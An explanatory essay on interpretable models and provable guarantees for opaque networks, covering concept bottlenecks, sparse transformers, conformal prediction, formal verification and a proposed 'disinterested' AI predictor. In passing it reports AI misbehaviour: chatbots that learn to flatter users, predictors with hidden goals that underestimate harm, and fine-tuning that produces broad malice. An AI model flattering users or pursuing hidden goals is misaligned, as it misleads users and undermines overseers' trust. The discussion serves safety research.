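If a naive forecast has an error of 100, a simple formula 40 and the best possible rule 20, the formula is 75% complete. When the data contain many observations for every combination of inputs, analysts can estimate the lowest achievable error from a table of averages. Otherwise they use the error of a flexible learned system as the estimate. Several studies that used learned systems this way found economic models nearly complete, for instance in predicting choices between simple lotteries and cooperation in a repeated game. More data might still reveal patterns that both kinds of model missed. If a model really is nearly complete, a better formula won't help much, and the analyst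 needs to measure new variables.

### The record on tables of data

A well-known review from before the latest learned systems supports Rudin. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning would be about 0.72 to 0.78. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by the equivalent of raising an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. Much of its apparent superiority may therefore have come from poor testing, as Efron had warned. However, the typical study had only 1,250 patients, which is few for a flexible method.

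*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave flexible methods far more variables to use. The 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, recorded from a child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse. The simple model was therefore nearly complete, but mostly because no one could predict much.

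Newer systems have weakened the case that small tables favour simple models. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a table with known outcomes and some new rows, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. The old advice that flexible methods need many more cases was based on the assumption that they start from nothing, but TabPFN has already learned what tables tend to look like.

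*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated comparison on 51 data sets, which its organisers selected from more than 1,000. Boosted trees remain strong, but neural networks have caught up when they are given enough time and several versions are averaged. Pre-trained systems such as TabPFN do best on the smaller tables. Explainable boosting machines rank below the best boosted trees. In November 2025, TabPFN's developers reported that version 2.5 had overtaken tuned trees.

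Rankings of this kind show which model wins more often, but not by how much. On TabArena's Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of comparisons. A model with an AUC of 0.801 on every data set would win every comparison against one with 0.800, but few hospitals would give up a readable model for that difference. TabArena does show that Rudin's claim can't be a general law about tables, because more flexible models win too regularly for chance to explain. Whether the accuracy lost by using a readable model matters depends on the table, and a developer can check with little effort by fitting an explainable boosting machine alongside TabPFN and comparing their errors.

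### Why words and pixels are different

Rudin's argument starts from columns that are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of previous offences. A single pixel has no such meaning. Shifting a photograph of a cat slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel value, but the photograph still shows a cat. An additive model with one curve per pixel would be easy to plot but useless. Text has the same problem, because a model with one curve for the count of each word gives the same output for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

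The Rashomon set of a language model may well be enormous, as the differences between retrained copies suggest. But the readable trees and curves that people know how to write perform far too poorly to belong to it, so its size doesn't help designers find a readable model. They have instead tried to make one part of a large network readable, or to make all of its parts simpler.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

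A *concept bottleneck* divides a model in two. The first part turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "yellow wings" or "hooked beak". The second part, often a simple weighted sum, turns those scores into the answer, such as the species of bird. People can see which concepts produced an answer, and can correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes. The first part is usually an ordinary neural network, so the reason it detected a hooked beak remains unclear.

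The method depends on a good list of concepts. If two species differ only in their legs and the list doesn't mention legs, a strict bottleneck can't separate them. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which replaces the weighted sum with a language model, acknowledges that incomplete lists limit what its version can represent. Many designs therefore add a second path for information that no concept covers. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these hybrids recover some of the accuracy that strict bottlenecks lose, and that designers train them to use the extra path as little as possible.

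Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem called *leakage*. For example, a score named "sports" might also encode a person's gender. A developer who changed that score would see exactly the effect that the weighted sum predicts, but would misunderstand why the change had that effect.

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced in February, applies the idea on a much larger scale. It has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many that it learned without names. For each possible next token, the model's score is an exact sum:

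score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. Guide Labs reports that the two kinds together account for 87.6% of the score before the model learns to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards. The share from named concepts alone could be much smaller. For example, if named concepts contributed 3 units, unnamed concepts 4 and the remainder 1, all concepts together would account for 7/8 of the score, or 88%, but named concepts would account for only 3/8. Learning to follow instructions also made the named and unnamed parts overlap more.

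The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argues that this design costs little. It compares small models with and without the concept layer, trained on the same data, and finds only small changes in how loss falls with computation. The layer made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's, so its relative burden shrinks as models grow. The same handicap at small sizes makes the fitted improvement look steeper than it is, as the report acknowledges. At 8 billion parameters, its benchmark comparison is with models from other developers:

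| Average score | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| After instruction training, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B's training text contained little mathematics or code, so these gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer alone. Guide Labs saw a more direct sign of the concept layer's effect when it tried removing the remainder, which would have sent every prediction through the concepts. The model became noticeably less capable, so Guide Labs put the remainder back.

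Developers can also use named concepts to control the model, by adding a concept's direction to its internal activations. In early tests on 72 concepts, about a third never became active, however strong the intervention, because the model had not encountered such interventions in training. Short periods of training with these interventions helped. The method then scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the concept appears with how fluent the text is. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

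### Networks with very few connections

Another approach lets the network learn its own concepts but limits the connections between its neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

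The team tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could make it reliably. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

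Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. As a simplified example, suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average exceeds 0.15. For a list inside another list, the average after ten tokens is 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. After 20 tokens the average is only 0.1, so it writes one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error in the real model, and they did. Long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that the method is not unique to the sparse model.

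Even single weights can become readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in the ordinary network used for comparison.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and expect that they will probably never match the most capable models. When the total number of parameters was fixed, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of remaining weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. The team chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a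 researcher's time.

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal numbers at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and carried this change across the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception, because a readable copy of the whole model would take too much computation.

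## What guarantees can be attached to a model that stays opaque?

When a readable network would cost too much, researchers can leave the network opaque and try to prove something useful about it anyway. Their methods give different guarantees and rest on different assumptions:

| Approach | What it offers | Main assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | A margin that covers the error in, say, 90% of cases | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases | Any promise about a particular case |
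| Double machine learning and prediction-powered inference | An interval for one chosen quantity | The data include every common cause, or a random sample of true values | The network's individual outputs |
| Formal verification | Limits on the output for every input in a region | The region and the limits capture what people want | Inputs outside the region, and very large networks |
| Analytic estimation | An accurate average without running any examples | The weights are random | Trained networks |

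### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Suppose a nursery has a network that estimates a plant's height from a photograph. The staff photograph and measure 99 plants that were not in the network's training data, and record the size of its error on each. For a 90% target, they use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 1.8 cm and the network estimates the next plant at 14 cm, the interval runs from 12.2 to 15.8 cm.

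The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 calibration plants and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Plants picked at random from the same greenhouse satisfy this. The proof has four steps:

1. The network was fixed before the staff picked the plants, so the 100 errors are exchangeable too.
2. If no two errors are equal, the new plant's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest).
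3. The new error is within the margin exactly when no more than 89 of the calibration errors are smaller, which means that its rank is 90 or lower.
4. Ninety of the 100 equally likely ranks satisfy this, so the probability is 90%.

Ties can only raise the probability. With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The proof does not depend on the network's form or accuracy. An inaccurate network gets a wide margin. A classical prediction interval, by contrast, is valid only if the formula and the assumed error distribution are right.

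The 90% is an average over all plants, and coverage can be much lower for some kinds. Suppose 80% of the plants are dwarfs, for which the network's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 20% are climbers, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. With many calibration plants, the margin is about 2.8 cm, which covers the error for 99.5% of the dwarfs but only 52% of the climbers. The staff can fix this by calibrating the two kinds separately, if they know in advance which groups matter and have enough plants in each. They can't extend the fix to every individual plant. Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, showed that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input only if its intervals are infinitely wide on average.

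The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration plants, the true coverage of a particular margin varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so an unlucky nursery might get 86%. With 9,999 plants, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new plant is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If the errors are normally distributed and dimmer light in a new greenhouse doubles them, a margin that used to cover 90% covers 59%. Statisticians can correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but only if they know how much the frequency of each kind of case has changed and the relation between photographs and heights stays the same.

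### Conformal guarantees for language models

A language model's answer has no single error to measure, so researchers need a different score. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into separate claims and score the system's confidence in each one. For 99 calibration questions, people mark which claims are false, and the researchers record the highest confidence score given to a false claim for each question. The 90th smallest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. By the same ranking argument, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claim remains.

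An empty answer also contains no false claims, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an answer is useful. Mohri and Hashimoto report that they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness in their tests and still keep most of the original text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that returns several answers instead of shortening one. It keeps sampling until it meets a calibrated stopping rule. The resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer with the chosen probability, but the user still has to work out which one it is.

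These guarantees are averages too, so a system could meet a 90% target by being very reliable on biographies and unreliable on medicine. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adjusts the threshold to the kind of question, which makes coverage more even across topics the developer specifies.

The exchangeability assumption is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a greenhouse, because misbehaviour rates can change from week to week, as Williams and colleagues found. People trying to extract false or dangerous answers also choose questions because they make the system fail, so their questions aren't a random draw from the developer's calibration data.

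### Keeping the network out of the conclusion

Many studies estimate a single number, such as an average or the effect of a treatment, so they don't need a guarantee for each prediction. A network can help estimate that number without anyone having to trust the network.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, corrects a large set of predictions with a small set of true values. Suppose the nursery wants the average height of 10,000 plants and has measured a random 100 of them. The estimate is

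average prediction for all plants + average of (true height − prediction) for the measured plants.

If the predictions average 12.4 cm and are on average 0.6 cm too high for the measured plants, the corrected estimate is 11.8 cm. This correction removes the network's bias, whatever its cause.

The gain in precision depends on how accurate the network is. If heights have a standard deviation of 3 cm, the 100 measurements alone give a standard error of 0.30 cm. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 cm, as precise as measuring about 830 plants by hand. If the predictions vary as much as the heights but are unrelated to them, the standard error is 0.42 cm, which is worse than ignoring the network. A later version of the method estimates how much weight to give the predictions. However accurate the network is, the measured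 plants must be a random sample. If the staff measure only the plants nearest the door, the correction is right for those plants but may be wrong for the others.

Developers who use automated graders to count misbehaviour could correct the counts with the same method, by having people check a random sample of replies. The method would help least with rare misbehaviour, because the sample might include no cases of it.

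*Double machine learning* estimates an effect. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2018), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from an equation such as

height = θ × scoops + g(X) + error,

where θ is the growth from one scoop of fertiliser, X is everything recorded about a plant's conditions, and g can be any function. The researcher wants θ and has no interest in g. One network predicts height from X and another predicts scoops from X. The researcher subtracts both sets of predictions and fits a line to what is left over.

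The gardener's six plants show why this works. Plants in the sunny bed averaged 1 scoop and 11 cm in height, while those in the shaded bed averaged 3 scoops and 7 cm. Subtracting each bed's averages leaves −1, 0 and 1 scoops, with corresponding heights of −1, 0 and 1 cm, in both beds. The slope is 1 cm per scoop, the same as in the regression that included shade. Simple averages are enough for two beds, but a network could help if X contained hundreds of soil readings.

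A simpler method uses a single network to estimate how tall each plant would be without fertiliser, subtracts that estimate from the plant's height, and fits a line through the origin to the remainder. The table compares the two methods when the networks are wrong about the shaded bed. All the height predictions there are too low by the stated number of centimetres, and the second network's predictions of scoops are too high by the same number.

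| Size of the mistake | Error in θ, one network | Error in θ, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.00015 |

With two networks instead of one, the error in θ shrinks with the square of the networks' mistakes rather than in proportion to them, because a mistake about height adds error to θ only if the other network is also wrong about scoops. Moderately accurate networks can therefore give a reliable interval for θ. Researchers also train the networks on one part of the data and subtract their predictions in another, because a network that had memorised the heights it was trained on would leave no variation in them from which to estimate θ.

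The interval is reliable only if X includes the common causes of fertiliser use and the outcome. As with an ordinary regression coefficient, leaving one out makes the estimate of θ wrong, and a larger data set then gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. Some plants in similar conditions must also have received different amounts of fertiliser, or there is nothing to compare.

### Proving limits for every input

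A conformal prediction guarantee that allows one failure in ten is too weak for a system that steers aircraft. *Formal verification* proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region, or finds an input for which it does not.

The smallest interesting case is a network with two neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z). For x between −1 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, because f(x) is just the size of x without its sign. The fastest method, *interval arithmetic*, computes a range for each neuron and passes it on. Both neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the sum is at most 2. That limit is correct but twice as high as necessary, because the method treats the neurons as if both could reach 1 at once, although one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1.

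Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons by such lines gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the limit is exact. Another option is to split the region. The first neuron is off when x is between −1 and 0, and the second is off when x is between 0 and 1. In both cases the sum is at most 1.

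In deeper networks, the straight lines leave gaps that grow from layer to layer, so programs combine the two ideas. In a procedure called *branch and bound*, they compute linear limits, split the problem where these are too loose, and discard each part once they prove it safe. This is impractically slow in the worst case, since 300 neurons that can each be on or off have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best programs have nevertheless converged on this approach, running on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the limits as much as possible. It settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

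### How large a network can a program verify?

The following year's contest is the most recent measure of scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 553 networks and 3,618 tasks. These are some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network's job | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
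| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying small pictures with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generating pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying pictures | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the contest, and a program can run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a task is. Some VGGNet16 tasks let only one pixel change, which leaves a tiny region to check, while others let every pixel change.

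The transformers better show how far verification is from handling a chatbot. Their designers deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep so that the verification programs might be able to check them. The transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the programs must determine whether the answer can change if every colour value moves by at most 1/255. Steerling-8B, a modest language model, has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

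Programs that can't prove a limit sometimes give a weaker result. Two entrants from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, use conformal methods on networks too large for a proof, so their guarantee for those networks is only probabilistic. Another entrant, SobolBox, tests many inputs, searches near the extremes and may then report that a limit holds without proving it. In the main track in 2025, SobolBox gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA.

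Verification programs can have bugs, so the contest includes artificial problems with known answers. Such checks matter more as people write less of the code. Anthropic's model Claude took two months to write vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 contest.

A subtler problem is that many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a limit on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules specify which software must be used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

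A valid proof may also cover the wrong inputs. SafeNLP, one of the language benchmarks, includes tasks such as detecting when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts them. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's wording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't apply to the language model that produced the numbers.

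### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from networks to their effects on the world. The approach has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that a system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might show that harm is impossible or that its probability is below some limit.

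An opaque AI could propose a plan or write a program, and the verifier would check that output instead of analysing the network. This could avoid the size limits of network verification, because checking a plan can be much easier than finding one.

Suppose a watering robot must never pour more than 1 litre a day into a pot. If, in the world model, the pump delivers 0.2 litres a minute, the verifier can prove that any plan with at most five minutes of watering a day is safe. If the real pump delivers 0.3 litres a minute, five minutes of watering pours 1.5 litres and the pot overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake.

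A more cautious world model could allow for any flow between 0.1 and 0.4 litres a minute. The robot may then water for at most 2.5 minutes. But if the plant also needs at least 0.3 litres a day, the robot has to water for at least three minutes in case the flow is low, so no plan satisfies both requirements. Allowing for a wider range of possibilities makes a guarantee more trustworthy but can make it impossible to obtain. To narrow the range, the gardener would have to measure the pump's flow, which takes observation rather than proof.

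Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and people can't describe the physical world in enough detail to carry the strongest guarantees over to it. A proof that a new molecule will never harm anyone, for example, would need an accurate model of human biology. Writing the specification is just as difficult. "At most 1 litre a day" is easy to check but doesn't stop the robot from spraying the neighbour's laundry, and a complete definition of harm would have to settle cases that people still argue about. A short specification is therefore likely to be another proxy objective, even if the system provably satisfies it.

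Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models when they design bridges and aircraft, and that AI could help to write and test better ones. This argument is good for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as a pump or a power grid, but much weaker for a general assistant, whose effects depend mainly on what people do with its answers.

### Estimating an average without samples

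Verification deals with the worst input in a region, but developers often want an average, such as how frequently a network does something dangerous. They usually estimate it by running the network on many examples. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, published a method called *cumulant propagation* that calculates some averages directly from the weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

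*Cumulants* are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or, for several neurons, the table of their covariances), and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a normal distribution, whose higher cumulants are all zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates how each layer changes them.

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this works. Let x be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The output then has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363, both from exact formulas. Now add another neuron, ReLU(f(x) − 1), and estimate its average output:

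| What the calculation keeps from the first layer | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Mean only | 0 |
| Mean and variance, treating f(x) as normal | 0.153 |
| The whole distribution (exact answer) | 0.167 |

The mean alone gives zero because 0.798 − 1 is negative. Adding the variance accounts for the times when f(x) exceeds 1. The remaining gap is there because f(x) isn't normal, which higher cumulants would correct for. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well.

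Matrix multiplications change the cumulants in a simple way. For the nonlinear step, Wu and colleagues approximate the activation function with the first few terms of a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. They prove that, for random networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. They also tested the method on ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

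The experiments used networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was usually 10 to 100 times smaller, and sometimes more. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but their current program spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

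Rare events, which ordinary sampling tends to miss, are the most interesting case for safety. The method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Importance sampling can also estimate the probabilities of rare events, but it has to find examples of them first.

None of this applies yet to networks in practical use. Training gives the weights structure, so the contributions to a neuron no longer behave like unrelated random numbers. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network's weights stopped being random as it learned. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structure will require a record of the training.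 The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, which doesn't exist for the messages people send to a chatbot.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless repeat a bold conjecture from the same group, that analyzing a network's mechanism can match any estimation procedure if the analyst knows how training produced the weights. If this is true, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The results for random networks are the first evidence for the conjecture, but they come from the case where the mathematics is easiest.

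### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guarantee about training instead of a finished network. They describe a system that only estimates the probability that statements are true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed set of data.

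The design has two main safeguards against hidden goals. First, before training, a program labels most texts as things that somebody said, so "the earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the earth is flat". The predictor then has to explain why people make such claims, which should make it less likely to imitate them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, but flattery would earn this predictor no reward. When people use the system, a separate *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

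The remaining danger is a predictor that happens to underestimate the harm on just the questions where it matters. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Their theorem is that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

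Suppose that in each band, one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common. Then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This limit holds within each band, so it also holds for any weighted average of the bands.

The guarantee therefore depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration, and they call the claim that R is small a conjecture, not yet formally established for specific scenarios.

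The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the illustration, because errors in a network often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates the harm of gradual emotional manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If that flaw occurred in one predictor in 1,000, R would be at least 1/1,000. Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced malice across many unrelated questions more easily than narrowly harmful behaviour, even though the broad malice seems to require much more coordination. Their models had learned from harmful examples, which Bengio's predictor would treat only as evidence of what people write. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does show that counting the separate errors can greatly underestimate how common a pattern is.

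The limit on C is also supported by an argument, not a proof. Training that doesn't reward consequences doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, but its inductive bias could favour them by accident. The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data don't reveal the hazard. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. They specify what the labelling program must achieve but don't supply one.

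Experiments could count against the conjecture. Researchers could train many predictors, sort them into bands by loss and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is large, but a search of 10,000 predictors that found none would prove little, since a sample of that size would probably miss a kind that makes up one in a million.
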